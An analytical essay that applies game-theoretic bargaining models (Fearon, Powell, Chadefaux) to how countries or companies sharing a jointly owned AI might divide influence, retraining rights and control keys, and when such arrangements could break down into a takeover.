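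Fearon uses S-shaped curves instead of straight lines for his theorem. One formula that produces them is p(x) = xᵃ/(xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ), which is flat in the middle if a is below 1 and steep there if a is above 1. Suppose A has a share of 0.2. If a is 0.5, A would win a third of the time, which is more than ten points above its share, so A is dissatisfied and any such path must raise its share. If a is 2, A would win only about 6% of the time, so B is dissatisfied even though it already has 80% of the influence, and A's share must fall.

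The theorem covers cases in which each party would be dissatisfied at some division. If p is flat and the starting shares aren't extreme, every peaceful path that moves in only one direction leads to a central zone where neither party is dissatisfied. If p is steep and such a path starts where one party is dissatisfied, it leads to the removal or near-removal of the weaker party. When both parties value shares linearly, the central zone shrinks towards an even split as their costs become very small or they become very patient. A flat p then leads to that split, and a steep p leads to near-removal of the weaker party from any starting point except an even split.

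The straight-line examples don't quite meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, but they follow the same pattern. With b = 0.5, the central zone runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A gets 0.7 if it makes all the offers, and by symmetry it would get 0.3 if B made them all. Making all the offers instead of none therefore gives a side 40 more percentage points of influence, but it can't push the other side below 30%.

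Hirshleifer's work on contests offers some support. In a model where each side divides its resources between arms and production, a steep enough success function again rules out a lasting division between two parties. Fearon notes that the reason is different: both sides would want to spend everything on arms, which leaves nothing to share.

The theorem describes where peaceful paths lead, but doesn't guarantee that the parties will stay at peace under every procedure. It doesn't cover paths that switch back and forth, which Fearon considers implausible, or the case p(x) = x, in which neither party is ever dissatisfied. In one procedure Fearon describes, both sides name their demands at the same time and fight if these don't add up to exactly the whole. Almost any path is then possible, including war, as long as the shares move slowly. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*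 (2025) constructs another kind of outcome in a model where today's division becomes the next starting point. Starting from an even split, each player stays flexible, holds out for everything, or holds out for half, and very patient players waste almost nothing.

A steep function also leaves the outcome open if the parties start in the middle. With b = 1.5, both would accept an even split forever, but if A makes all the offers, it removes B within 30 periods. Fearon conjectures that such a split would last if both parties had to agree to any change, because whichever side stood to lose could refuse. The reasoning seems sound, and it may be the most useful idea in the paper for two owners of an AI. B wouldn't need to make the success function flat if it could really block every change.

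With more than two owners, an equal division may be harder to keep. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models players who compete by building up power, which raises their chances of winning later conflicts over resources. Competition between closely matched players can preserve equality in a small group, but beyond some group size equality becomes unstable and only dictatorships and concentrated oligarchies last. Hwang and Jeon, in *The Emergence and Persistence of Oligarchy*, model something more like a committee, where each bargain sets the players' voting weights and their chances of making the next proposal. One or two players end up with the power, depending on the initial shares. Neither paper models a shared AI, and Papazyan's players spend resources to build power instead of receiving it in a settlement. Still, a result for A and B may not carry over to a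 project with nine founding countries.

### Losing a shared AI without a fight

Suppose A and B have shared an AI for 20 years and have never come close to a breakdown. We can infer that B has preferred each settlement to a fight, but not that the settlements were fair or that B will still have any influence in another 20 years. In the model, both a lasting 70–30 split and B's complete removal can happen without conflict.

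*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similar loss for humanity as a whole. People could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, decision-making and other roles, without any coordinated attempt to seize power. This loss would come from competition with machines rather than a series of bargains, but a safeguard designed to detect only sudden betrayal would miss both kinds of loss.

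Forethought's draft treaty is meant to be temporary. Its members would have to make a definitive arrangement within five years of the project reaching its goal, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The interim shares would therefore affect both decisions under the treaty and each member's bargaining power in the final negotiation. Until then, the United States, with its 52%, would be in much the same position as Fearon's A on ordinary decisions, while the others would have to accept the result or use whatever leverage they have outside the vote.

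A principal could also take control gradually without any formal proposal. *Salami tactics* are repeated small grabs that leave the other side to accept the result or bear some loss to reverse it. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), they are most attractive when retaliation would be damaging, the victim is unlikely to undo the grab, the grab is easy, there is more to take later, and the aggressor can calm fears that it will take more. If A runs the data center, it might change the AI's training examples a little in each update. B would find this hard to detect and harder to reverse, and shutting down the AI over one biased update would look absurd. In Fearon's model, A doesn't need to reassure B, because B expects the later demands and accepts anyway. A real owner that believes A's reassurances could give up its share faster than the model predicts.

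Weak parties may also resist more often than the model predicts. Fearon asks why small states sometimes fight wars they are almost certain to lose, as Denmark did against Prussia in the 1860s and Finland against the Soviet Union in 1939. They may have wanted to build a reputation or hoped that another power would help them, and their leaders may have had different interests from their citizens. An owner with 5% of an AI could have similar reasons to fight. It might want to show the owners of other shared systems that it doesn't give in, or it might expect a court or an ally to intervene.

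### What makes the success function flat or steep

When b = 0.5, the line is p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x. Each side has a 25% chance of winning that doesn't depend on its share, and the other 50% is divided in proportion to influence. For a shared AI, the success function is therefore flatter when more of each principal's strength comes from things the agreement doesn't divide.

In Forethought's proposal, for example, the founding members include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the project would depend on their part of the semiconductor supply chain. If the Netherlands could stop shipments of the machines that make advanced chips, it would have some leverage with 1% of the votes and not much more with 5%. This leverage would shrink once the project had enough chips, or once the AI had helped someone else build the machines.

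The same proposal would require members to stop training frontier models outside the project. This ban may make the world safer, and it gives the project more time to be careful. But a country that has given up its own AI program has less to fall back on in a dispute, so its prospects depend more on its share of the joint project. The ban therefore probably makes p steeper, even if every member gives up the same thing.

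Shared technical control has the opposite effect. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses systems that can train or run a model only if all parties agree. Each party could hold a different part of the model's parameters. The parties could also use cryptography to split every parameter between them, or run the model in encrypted form so that nobody can use it without everyone's key. A principal with 10% of the influence would then have the same veto as one with 90%, and A couldn't seize a working system just by winning more votes. The veto would also turn a formal right to be consulted into real authority. But the paper treats these methods as open problems.

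Kill switches that every founder can use also keep leverage from depending on share size, as do data centers that stay in the same place when votes change hands. If each extra 10% of the votes instead came with 10% more of the chips, access keys and security staff, each of these gains would raise A's odds.

The success function becomes steeper when an advantage compounds. Patell and Guest mention that a small lead in AI development could grow into a much larger one. The same could happen inside a joint project if A used a slightly larger share for research that made its own engineers more productive, and then used their work to get still more out of the AI. Patell and Guest also warn that penalties can become less effective as AI changes the balance of power. A's promise to pay $50 billion if it misuses its lead may reassure B today, but the penalty would do little to deter A if the AI later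 made it a hundred times richer.

The effect of a concession also depends on what the parties are dividing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists things that AI systems might negotiate over, including how to allocate computing power and what to write in a jointly trained successor's model spec, the document that describes how it should behave. Moving 1% of the computing time from B to A probably changes the odds little, and the parties can move it back next month. A sentence in the successor's spec about whose instructions take priority in a dispute could change the odds far more.

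A merely flat function may not protect B if A makes all the offers. By Fearon's formula, with c = 1 and δ = 0.9, B keeps some influence from every starting point only if b is below 0.8. Even when B has almost no share left, its chance of winning a fight must be worth more than it would lose by fighting. At b = 0.5, B would still have a 25% chance of winning, worth 2.5, and would lose 1 by fighting. At b = 0.9, its chance would be 5%, worth only 0.5, so it would let A take the last of its influence without resisting.

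A higher cost of breakdown can therefore hurt B. Suppose the owners install safeguards that would wreck much of the AI if either tried to seize it, raising each owner's cost of fighting from 1 to 2. With b = 0.5 and A making all the offers, B's lasting share drops from 30% to 10%, because A can demand more before B would rather fight. If every change needs both owners' consent and Fearon's conjecture is right, the same safeguards would help B. Neither owner would then be dissatisfied with any division that gave A between 10% and 90%, so an even split could survive a much larger change in the odds.

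## When a concession is too large to be safe

In Fearon's model, A and B avoid a fight because A can always ask for a little less, which always makes the change in the odds slightly smaller. But some parts of a shared AI can't be divided, such as a password or the right to approve the next training run. If even a small concession would give A one of these, B may prefer a fight to conceding anything.

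### The most that A can promise

Suppose A is about to become stronger. B can still fight at the old odds, so A has to offer B at least as much as a fight would give it. Let V be the value of all the AI's output from now on, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what A and B could each get through a breakdown in period t.

A can give B all of this period's output, which is worth 1. Its promises about later periods are less reliable, as in the two-round example. Next period A could secure M_A(t+1) by fighting, so B has no reason to believe a promise that would leave A with less. The most that B can expect from peace is therefore

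1 + δ[V − M_A(t+1)]

If M_B(t) is larger than this, B fights. One period's output plus the discounted value of everything afterwards is simply V, so we can rewrite the comparison as

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side is the increase in what A can secure from one period to the next, after discounting. The right side is the bargaining surplus. When the increase is larger than the surplus, bargaining fails no matter who makes the offers. Powell calls this the *inefficiency condition*, because a fight destroys value the two sides could have shared.

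For example, suppose A's odds of winning a fight are 30% now and will be 80% from the next period on, whatever the principals agree. Each side still loses 1 if they fight. B can secure 7 − 1 = 6 by fighting now. From the next period on, A can secure 8 − 1 = 7, which leaves at most 3 for B. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to B, so B prefers to fight. After discounting, what A can secure rises by 0.9 × 7 − 2 = 4.3, which is more than the surplus of 10 − 2 − 6 = 2.

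Part of the problem is that A can't pay B enough at once. B would need another 2.3 periods' worth of output for peace to be as good for it as fighting. If A had that much money from another source, it would pay, because it would still end up with 4 instead of the 2 it expects from fighting.

Bargaining power also affects how large a rise in A's odds B would accept. If B made all the offers, it would keep the whole surplus in later periods and could accept a rise from 30% to about 54%. If A made all the offers, B would expect only its fighting payoff from the next period on, and it would fight to prevent a rise to 35%.

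Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and legislation. In the coup model, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs and a rich elite can stage a coup, which is worthwhile only when the economy is doing badly. The poor would like to buy off the rich with low taxes. But one period of low taxes isn't enough, and the rich know that the poor can raise taxes again once the economy recovers, so they stage the coup while the economy is still weak.

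Rui de Figueiredo's model of political parties may fit a shared AI better. In it, a party that rarely wins elections but is currently in office may protect its policies with rigid procedures that its opponents can't undo, even though the policies then work less well. A principal with temporary control of training could similarly build its goals into the next model in a way that is hard to reverse, even though this would make the model somewhat less useful.

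If nothing changes from one period to the next, the condition cannot hold, because A can secure no more later than it can now. It is less clear how often the condition holds in practice. Powell suspects that economic growth shifts military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, though he admits that realistic numbers are hard to find for such simple models. He finds rapid shifts more plausible in legislatures, where a party gains large powers as soon as it has a majority. A shared AI with voting thresholds would resemble a legislature in this respect.

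### The right to approve retraining

Suppose A and B each have half the influence, but A would win a fight 65% of the time, perhaps because its engineers know the system better. Any share above one half also brings the right to approve retraining. A could use this right to make the AI favor its side in a dispute, which would raise its chance of winning to 90%. A makes all the offers, δ is 0.9, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. This illustration doesn't come from Fearon or Powell, but it includes the jump in p(x) that is Fearon's main route to conflict.

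A would rather fight than keep half the influence forever, because a fight is worth 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 to it and half the output forever is worth 5. B therefore has to concede something to avoid a fight. If B concedes even a little, it gets about 0.5 this period, but next period a fight will be worth 1 − 1 = 0 to it, so A can demand everything. Conceding is worth about 0.5 to B in total, while fighting now is worth 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, so B refuses and A fights.

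The fight leaves A and B with 8 of the 10 available. A permanent 60–40 split would have given A 6 and B 4, and both would have preferred any permanent share for A between 55% and 75% to fighting. But each of these splits also gives A the retraining right, and A can't commit to not exploiting it.

A much smaller jump would have the same effect. If A's odds after the concession are p, conceding is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × [10(1 − p) − 1] to B. This falls below 2.5 once p exceeds about 0.678, so a jump from 65% to just above 68% is enough. If B made all the offers, it could tolerate a jump to almost 88%, but would still refuse to give up the retraining right.

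Bargaining fails in this example, although it does not quite meet Powell's condition. The amount A can secure rises by 0.9 × 8 − 5.5 = 1.7, which is less than the surplus of 2. The condition is sufficient for a breakdown but not necessary, because it assumes that B could keep all of this period's output. Here B can keep at most half, since A gains the right to retrain only by taking more than half. If δ were 0.92, the rise would be 2.3 and the condition would hold.

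### Why a jump isn't enough

If A's odds at an even split were 55%, a fight would be worth 4.5 to A, less than the 5 it gets from half the output forever. B would still refuse to give up the retraining right, but A wouldn't fight over it, and the split would stay even. In Fearon's analysis, a jump leads to conflict only if one side is already dissatisfied.

With these numbers, A becomes dissatisfied when its odds at an even split pass 60%. An agreement that has worked for years could therefore fail without anyone proposing a new rule. If A hires several of B's best engineers and its odds rise from 55% to 65%, it will want more than half the influence, and the retraining right will prevent any deal. In Fearon's own example, a river separates two states, and whichever gains ground on the far bank can conquer the other. An even division at the river can last until one state becomes better at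 turning land into military strength.

Fearon uses this result to explain how imbalances of power could cause wars, as diplomats have long held they do. The weaker side could presumably avoid a fight by making concessions, but Fearon argues that it may refuse if even the smallest concession would ruin its position later.

Suppose B thinks the retraining right might raise A's odds to 90% but might instead leave them at 65%. B then concedes only if it puts the chance of the rise at about 11% or less. In the case of states that fear American AI, Patell and Guest think the United States would struggle to reassure a rival that was very confident of being dominated, but might succeed with one that had significant doubts. Significant doubts might not be enough in the retraining example, because B would need to be almost 90% confident that the right was harmless.

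### Influence that comes in blocks

Conflict is also possible when the odds p(x) change smoothly with the share. If the principals can only transfer influence in blocks, every transfer still moves the odds by at least a certain amount.

Suppose again that the line is flat with b = 0.5, and that A has 10% of the influence but a 30% chance of winning a fight, so A is dissatisfied. If the principals could divide influence as finely as they liked, B would concede gradually. Now suppose influence comes in blocks of five points, like seats on a 20-member board. At δ = 0.9, fighting is worth 6 to B and giving up one block is worth slightly more, so B concedes. At δ = 0.99, the AI's future output is worth 100, and fighting now is worth 69 to B. If B gives up a block instead, it gets 0.85 this period and a position worth 66.5 next period, for a total of about 66.7. This is less than B would get by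 fighting, so B refuses to concede and A fights.

Fearon finds that no block is too small to cause a fight if the parties are patient enough and one of them is dissatisfied. If neither is dissatisfied, the shares stay fixed. With the S-shaped success functions from his theorem, this makes moderate imbalances more dangerous than rough equality or extreme inequality. The smaller party presses for change when the success function p is flat, and the larger party does when p is steep.

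Many things principals might want from a shared AI are large and hard to split, such as the power to appoint the head of security, or a line in the next model's instructions about whose orders take priority. Fearon mentions electoral systems as a similar case, because the parties may have only a few workable systems to choose from.

Powell doesn't accept indivisibility as a separate cause of war, because both sides should prefer drawing lots to fighting with the same odds. In the retraining example, A and B could draw lots for the whole AI, with A winning 65% of the time. A's expected payoff would be 6.5 instead of 5.5, and B's would be 3.5 instead of 2.5.

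But if A loses the draw, it still has a 65% chance of winning a fight, and nothing forces it to hand over its keys. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. For owners of an AI, an indivisible right is then less of an obstacle than it looks, provided that something can force the loser of a draw to comply.

### How much a breakdown destroys

Fearon assumes that a fight causes a one-time loss, which becomes negligible for very patient parties, so it isn't surprising that they will fight over a tiny jump. Powell thinks it is more natural to assume that a fight destroys some fraction d of all value, present and future.

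Suppose B makes the offers and both sides are very patient, so that a single period's output hardly matters. If B fights at the old odds p, it expects (1 − p)(1 − d) of the total. If it concedes and A's odds jump to p′, A can secure p′(1 − d) and B keeps the rest, 1 − p′(1 − d). B prefers to fight when

p′ − p > d/(1 − d)

If a fight destroys a tenth of all value, the jump in the probability of winning has to be larger than 0.11. If it destroys a fifth, the jump has to be larger than 0.25. If it destroys half or more, no jump is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 1.

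Staying below this threshold prevents fighting only when the side that has to concede also has the bargaining power. If A is dissatisfied and makes all the offers, Powell finds that very patient parties can fight over a jump of any size, even when fighting destroys a lot.

A higher d also makes A easier to satisfy. The table uses Powell's formulas to apply both effects to the retraining example, where A has half the influence and its odds would rise by 0.25.

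| Fraction destroyed (d) | Jump that B can tolerate if it makes the offers | What A expects from a fight, as a share of the total | Result for very patient principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.585 | Breakdown |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.52 | Breakdown if A makes the offers; B can just afford to concede if it makes them |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.455 | A prefers to keep its half |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 | A prefers to keep its half |

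Taking over an AI could cause very little loss. If A can lock B out overnight by changing some access keys, the system keeps working and d might be only 0.02. Any concession that raises A's chance of winning by much more than two percentage points could then make bargaining break down, even if B makes the offers.

Waiting is also more dangerous when a takeover would destroy little value. Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power, since a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. If whoever moves first wins three times in four, a side's chance of winning falls from 75% to 25% when it lets the other move first. By Powell's formula, very patient parties are then sure to fight if a takeover destroys less than a third of the value.

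Even if power never shifts, the owners might fight so that they no longer have to guard against each other. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war or dictatorship. In Powell's model of this problem, at least one of two very patient sides prefers to fight if a fight would destroy less than the two together use for guarding. If A and B each used 6% of the AI's output to protect themselves from the other, 12% in total, and a takeover would destroy only 10%, at least one of them would have a reason to attempt a takeover.

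The prospect of a ruinous breakdown is a much stronger deterrent. Between nuclear powers, a fight over an AI could destroy far more than half of what they are dividing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that such rivals would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and they are unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed state over work that looks harmless. Their complacency would keep the peace, but it could also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of the AI.

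Conflict can happen even when its costs are ruinous. Suppose a fight would destroy half the value, but A has only 30% of the influence and would win 70% of the time. A expects 35% of the total from a fight, so it is still dissatisfied. If A also makes the offers, B may refuse a concession that would weaken it further.

### Why patience raises the risk

The more B cares about the future, the less willing it is to accept being weaker in every later period in exchange for one more period of peace.

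In the retraining example, the largest rise in A's odds that B would accept is from 65% to nearly 70% if δ is 0.86, to about 68% if δ is 0.9, and to barely above 65% if δ is 0.99. At δ = 0.8, A isn't dissatisfied, because half the output forever is worth 2.5 to it and a fight is worth 2.25. Raising δ, which makes both owners more patient, therefore turns a stable agreement into a breakdown.

Some of this effect comes from Fearon's fixed cost of fighting, but it remains if a fight instead permanently destroys a tenth of all value. With A making the offers, B would then give up the retraining right at δ = 0.4 and fight over it at δ = 0.5. A company that may be bankrupt in two years might sign an agreement that a government planning 50 years ahead would fight to avoid.

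### Slow shifts from outside the agreement

Colin Krainin (2017) showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that a slow shift in power can also cause war if it lasts long enough. Powell's condition might make slow shifts look safe because it compares one period with the next.

We can see why by extending Powell's reasoning over several periods. Suppose A's odds start at 30% and rise by ten points a period for five periods, because A is building its own data centers outside the agreement. What A can secure never rises by more than 0.7 from one period to the next, well below the surplus of 2. B still fights at the start, because fighting is worth 6 to it and waiting is worth at most 5.9. If B waits, the most it can get is the AI's entire output for five periods, worth about 4.1, plus whatever A can't secure after that. By then A's odds are 80% and it can secure 7 of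 the 10, which leaves B at most 3, worth about 1.8 after five periods of discounting.

For a shift that builds up over k periods, the condition becomes

δᵏM_A(t+k) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

More patient parties will fight over even slower shifts. Suppose δ is 0.99 and a fight would make each side lose a tenth of each period's output from then on. If A's odds again start at 30%, a rise of one percentage point per period for 40 periods is just enough to make B fight.

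In Fearon's result for p(x) = x, A also gains one point per period, for up to 50 periods, but B never fights. The difference is that A chooses the size of each demand in Fearon's model and asks only for a slice that B will accept. At an even split, one slice raises what A can secure from 4 to 4.1. After discounting, 4.1 next period is worth only 3.69 today, so the left side of the condition is negative, and it stays negative however many slices we add up.

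Nobody limits A's growth outside the shared AI to what B will accept. A might be willing to slow this growth to avoid a fight, but a promise to build fewer data centers next year is as hard to enforce as any other promise. Two owners could therefore divide influence over their shared AI in tiny, harmless steps and still end up fighting because of what one of them is building elsewhere.

### The time between renegotiations

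How much a concession changes the odds before B can respond depends partly on how quickly the AI improves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organization METR, reports that AI is rapidly getting better at the skills AI research needs and that its progress is getting harder to measure. METR tracks progress partly by *time horizons*, which rate a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person.

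In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28–47%.

Time horizons don't measure anyone's odds in a dispute, and an improvement that helps both owners equally might not change those odds. But if a concession gives A private use of the AI, it could be worth far more to A by the end of the year than when B agreed to it.

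Suppose, in the retraining example, a share above one half lets A use the AI for private research instead of giving it the right to approve retraining. With today's model, this would raise A's odds by three points. Assume for illustration that the effect grows tenfold over a year, or by about a fifth each month, and that B can end the research at the next meeting but can't take back what A has gained from it. If the owners meet every month, A's odds rise by about 3.6 points before B can act. If they meet once a year, the odds rise by about 30 points. When B makes the offers, it can tolerate a rise of a little over 20 points in either case, so it would agree to the research if meetings are monthly but fight over it if they are annual.

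Monthly meetings wouldn't help B if A made all the offers. B would then tolerate a rise of 2.8 points for a year of peace, but only about 0.2 points for a month. Monthly meetings also wouldn't help B if the concession was something A could use at once, such as a password.

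## Bargaining over power separately from benefits

In most of the breakdowns so far, B fights because A is about to become stronger. A loses from the fight too, so it might do better to give up some of its new strength. For example, if A's next data center would lead B to fight, A could give B some of the chips. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argues that a rising side would do this whenever it could, as countries have done with naval treaties and demilitarized zones. If so, a rapid shift in power isn't enough to explain a war unless something also stops the two sides from bargaining over the shift itself. Chadefaux doesn't write about AI, so the AI cases below extend his work.

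### How large a shift causes a fight

Chadefaux starts with a model in which the sides can divide only benefits, much like the earlier two-round example. The output is worth 1 in each of two periods, A makes the offers, and each side loses c if they fight. Suppose A has a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first period, δ is 0.9 and c is 0.1.

The two periods together are worth 1.9, so fighting at once gives B 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23. The best peace B can hope for is all of the first period's output, followed by whatever a fight would be worth in the second period. If A's odds are then p₂, this comes to 1 + 0.9(1 − p₂ − 0.1). With p₁ standing for A's odds in the first period, B prefers to fight when p₂ is greater than

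[(1 + δ)p₁ + (1 − δ)c]/δ = (0.57 + 0.01)/0.9 ≈ 0.64

Bargaining fails only if A's odds more than double. If A started with odds of 47% or more, no rise would be large enough. This is partly because the game is so short that the first period's output is more than half of everything at stake, so A can give B a great deal at once. When the AI will keep producing for decades, one period's output can compensate B for much less.

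### Adding capabilities to the offer

Chadefaux's dissertation, *Negotiating Power* (2009), divides what a side owns into *benefits*, which it enjoys, and *capabilities*, which let it harm or reward others. Capabilities determine each side's disagreement payoff, which he calls its power. In models of war, the sides usually divide only the benefits, and their power is taken as given. Chadefaux lets them divide the capabilities as well.

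Each of A's offers now has two parts, a share of this period's output and a share of the capabilities that will decide a fight next period. Chadefaux proves that the two sides then never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. In the proof, A offers to leave the capabilities as they are and to give each side a share of the output equal to its chance of winning.

With the numbers above, B gets 0.7 in the first period. In the second, A's chance of winning a fight is still 30%, so A demands 0.4 and leaves B 0.6. B's total is 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.24, slightly more than the 1.23 it expects from fighting. A's total is 0.66, compared with the 0.47 it expects from fighting.

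A can keep some of its growth in power. It could let its odds rise to 50% if it gave B 87% of the first period's output, because B would then get 0.87 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.23. The more output A gives B in the first period, the more power it can safely gain.

This works where a promise of future output fails, because A hands over the capabilities today. In the next round A still makes the largest demand it can, but from a weaker position. The model assumes that capabilities stay where the agreement put them until then. If A could secretly copy the AI between rounds, B would have little reason to accept.

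Patell and Guest make a similar distinction between measures that only make a side lose more if it breaks a promise and what they call *foreclosure guarantees*, which make the threatening action very difficult or impossible. In reply to the objection that restraint only benefits adversaries, they argue that avoiding a preventive war is in the United States' own interest, because such a war would be extremely damaging to the country even if it had a good chance of winning.

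### Separating the AI's goals from control of the AI

A principal can benefit from a shared AI by having it work towards their goals, and can separately have the capability to seize, stop or retrain it. The two can be divided in different proportions, so a principal could have 70% of the weight in the AI's goals but only half of the keys that control it.

Bargaining over power separately from benefits would prevent the breakdown in the retraining example. There, any share above one half also gave A the right to approve retraining, which would raise its odds from 65% to 90%. If both owners instead had to approve every retraining, whatever their shares, A could take more of the output without becoming stronger. If A makes all the offers, it demands 75% of the output and B accepts, because a quarter of the output forever is worth 2.5, the same as fighting. This is a poor deal for B, but A gets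 7.5 instead of 5.5 and nobody wrecks the AI.

The owners can separate benefits from capabilities more fully in some channels than in others, and custody looks the most promising. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would enforce agreed rules on the use of AI chips. A leading developer could use it to give another country permanent, private access to a model while preventing that country from modifying the model, passing it on or removing its safeguards. The same hardware could also require several countries to approve a large training run. B could then use the AI and have a say over retraining it, but could not retrain it alone.

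Some practical considerations favor bundling power and benefits again, though. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that partners may want the trained model itself, and that running it in several countries could be faster and more efficient. A principal that agrees to this for convenience also gives the others a copy they could retrain.

Votes on amending the agreement are easy, in principle, to separate from benefits. The sides can direct the AI's daily work according to their shares but require everyone's consent to change the rules or the keys. The design of a successor is harder to separate because one training run determines both whose goals the next AI will serve and whether it will take sides in a dispute.

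Income and research are the hardest benefits to separate from power, because A can use both in a dispute. The owners could reduce the problem by taking their benefits in forms that are difficult to turn into power, such as medical care for their citizens instead of cash or computing time. But a government that saves money on hospitals can spend the savings on increasing its power.

Some capabilities, such as the experience of A's engineers, are also impossible to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because a side can compensate by giving up something material. He suggests modeling power as MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ, where M is material strength, I is everything immaterial and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is one-half and A's expertise doubles, giving up half of its chips restores its original power. The formula assumes that expertise is useless without equipment, which may be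 reasonable for armies but doesn't fit an engineer who knows a password and needs only a laptop to use it.

Capabilities that can't be divided cause a different problem. Chadefaux's example is a country's first nuclear weapon. If A keeps it, B still wants to fight, but if A gives it up, A may have to fear the future instead. The owners of an AI can sometimes avoid this problem by splitting a key into parts that work only together.

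### When benefits are also capabilities

Chadefaux next considers a model in which power can't be separated from benefits, so a larger share of the benefits always improves a side's odds of winning a war. This is a two-period version of Fearon's model, except that Fearon assumed the two sides were equally patient. Chadefaux shows that bargaining can fail if one side is more patient than the other and the odds rise steeply with the share.

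His paper gives the condition without numbers, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose A has 30% of the influence and a 50% chance of winning, and each further point of influence raises that chance by two points. A takeover reduces each side's payoff by only 0.02. B is patient, with a δ of 0.9, so fighting is worth 1.9 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.93 to it. B will concede a share of at most about 37.2%. At that share, A's chance of winning would be 64.4%, and B would get 0.628 now and 0.336 next period, which also comes to 0.93 after discounting.

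If A is equally patient, it accepts. It gets 0.372 now and expects 0.664 next period, for a discounted total of 0.97, which is more than the 0.93 it would get from fighting. But if A's δ is only 0.5, the same concession is worth 0.704 to A, while a fight is worth 0.73. A needs at least 38.5% of the influence to accept, and B won't offer more than 37.2%, so they fight.

The obstacle is that most of what B concedes is future bargaining power, and A doesn't care much about the future. A might be a company that needs money within a year, while B is a government that plans decades ahead. The government has to consider the full damage to its later position, but the company places little value on that concession.

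If B could pay A without making A stronger, the difference in patience would not lead to a fight. B could give A half of this period's output and leave the odds even. A would get 0.76 and B about 0.932, so both would prefer this to fighting. B could also pay A more in exchange for some of A's control, which might suit an impatient company well. Owners who differ a lot in patience therefore have a particularly strong reason to divide an AI's income separately from control over it.

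Chadefaux suggests that autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. He warns that a government's patience is hard to observe, and his suggestion seems too speculative to guide the design of an agreement.

### A rival outside the agreement

A may refuse to weaken itself because it also has to deal with a third party. Suppose A and B share an AI, and A is in a separate dispute with C, which has its own AI. If A reassures B by giving it chips, A has fewer left to defend itself against C.

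Chadefaux models this with two disputes of equal size over two periods. A bargains with C and then with B in each period, and A makes the offers to B. A's odds in each dispute depend on everything it holds, so what it concedes to B also weakens it against C. Let p be A's chance of beating B now. Let q be C's chance of beating A next period if A has made a deal with B, q_w if A has fought B and won, and q_l if A has fought B and lost. A prefers to fight B when

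q > p·q_w + (1 − p)·q_l + (c_A + c_B)/δ

where c_A and c_B are the costs of the fight to A and B. The first two terms on the right are C's average chance after a fight between A and B. The last is what A and B save by avoiding the fight, all of which goes to A because it makes the offers.

For example, suppose A would beat B 60% of the time. C would then have a 30% chance of beating A if A had won and a 70% chance if A had lost, or 46% on average. If each side's cost is 0.05 and δ is 0.9, the threshold is about 57%. If a deal with B would leave C with a 60% chance, A is better off fighting B, even though A and B know everything about each other and could both gain from a deal.

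More outside rivals make this worse, because conceding to B weakens A against all of them. Chadefaux sees no clear way to prevent it. But the model leaves out alliances, and two owners of an AI who both fear C could well defend each other. They can also choose concessions that matter mainly between themselves. Chips are useful against anyone, but letting B veto changes to whose side the AI takes does little to help C. A veto over all retraining would be more dangerous for A, because B could delay an urgent security update during an attack by C.

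### Factions and successors

So far we have treated A as a single actor. But its leaders may have rivals at home, and what is best for A may not be best for those leaders.

In a model by Powell, A has one faction in power and one out of power. The leaders must give the other faction at least a fraction λ of whatever A gets, which is just enough to prevent a coup or a civil war. They stay in power with probability r if A makes a deal, and with probability r′ if A fights and wins. If A loses, both factions get nothing. As before, p is A's chance of winning and d is the fraction of value that a fight destroys. No deal satisfies both A's leaders and B when

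d[r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ] < p(1 − d)(r′ − r)(1 − 2λ)

Suppose a fight over the AI has even odds and destroys a tenth of its value. If A were a single actor, it would accept any share above 45%, and B would concede up to 55%. Now suppose A is a company whose managers might lose their jobs. They control 80% of what A gets if they keep their jobs, and get 20% if they lose them. They have a 50% chance of keeping their jobs after a deal and an 80% chance after a successful takeover of the AI.

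The managers expect to enjoy half of A's share from a deal. They expect 0.45 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.306, from a fight, so they hold out for a share of at least 61%. B won't offer that much, so the managers start a fight that neither B nor the company as a whole wants. The managers' rivals would be willing to promise them payment for accepting a deal, but nothing would hold the rivals to that promise once they were in charge.

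Handing capabilities to B would not by itself remove this motive, because the managers are worried about a shift in power inside A. A less one-sided division within A would help. If the losing faction got 40% instead of 20%, the managers would settle for about 50.4% and the two sides would reach a deal. B might also offer terms that help the managers keep their jobs afterward, though the other faction would presumably resent this.

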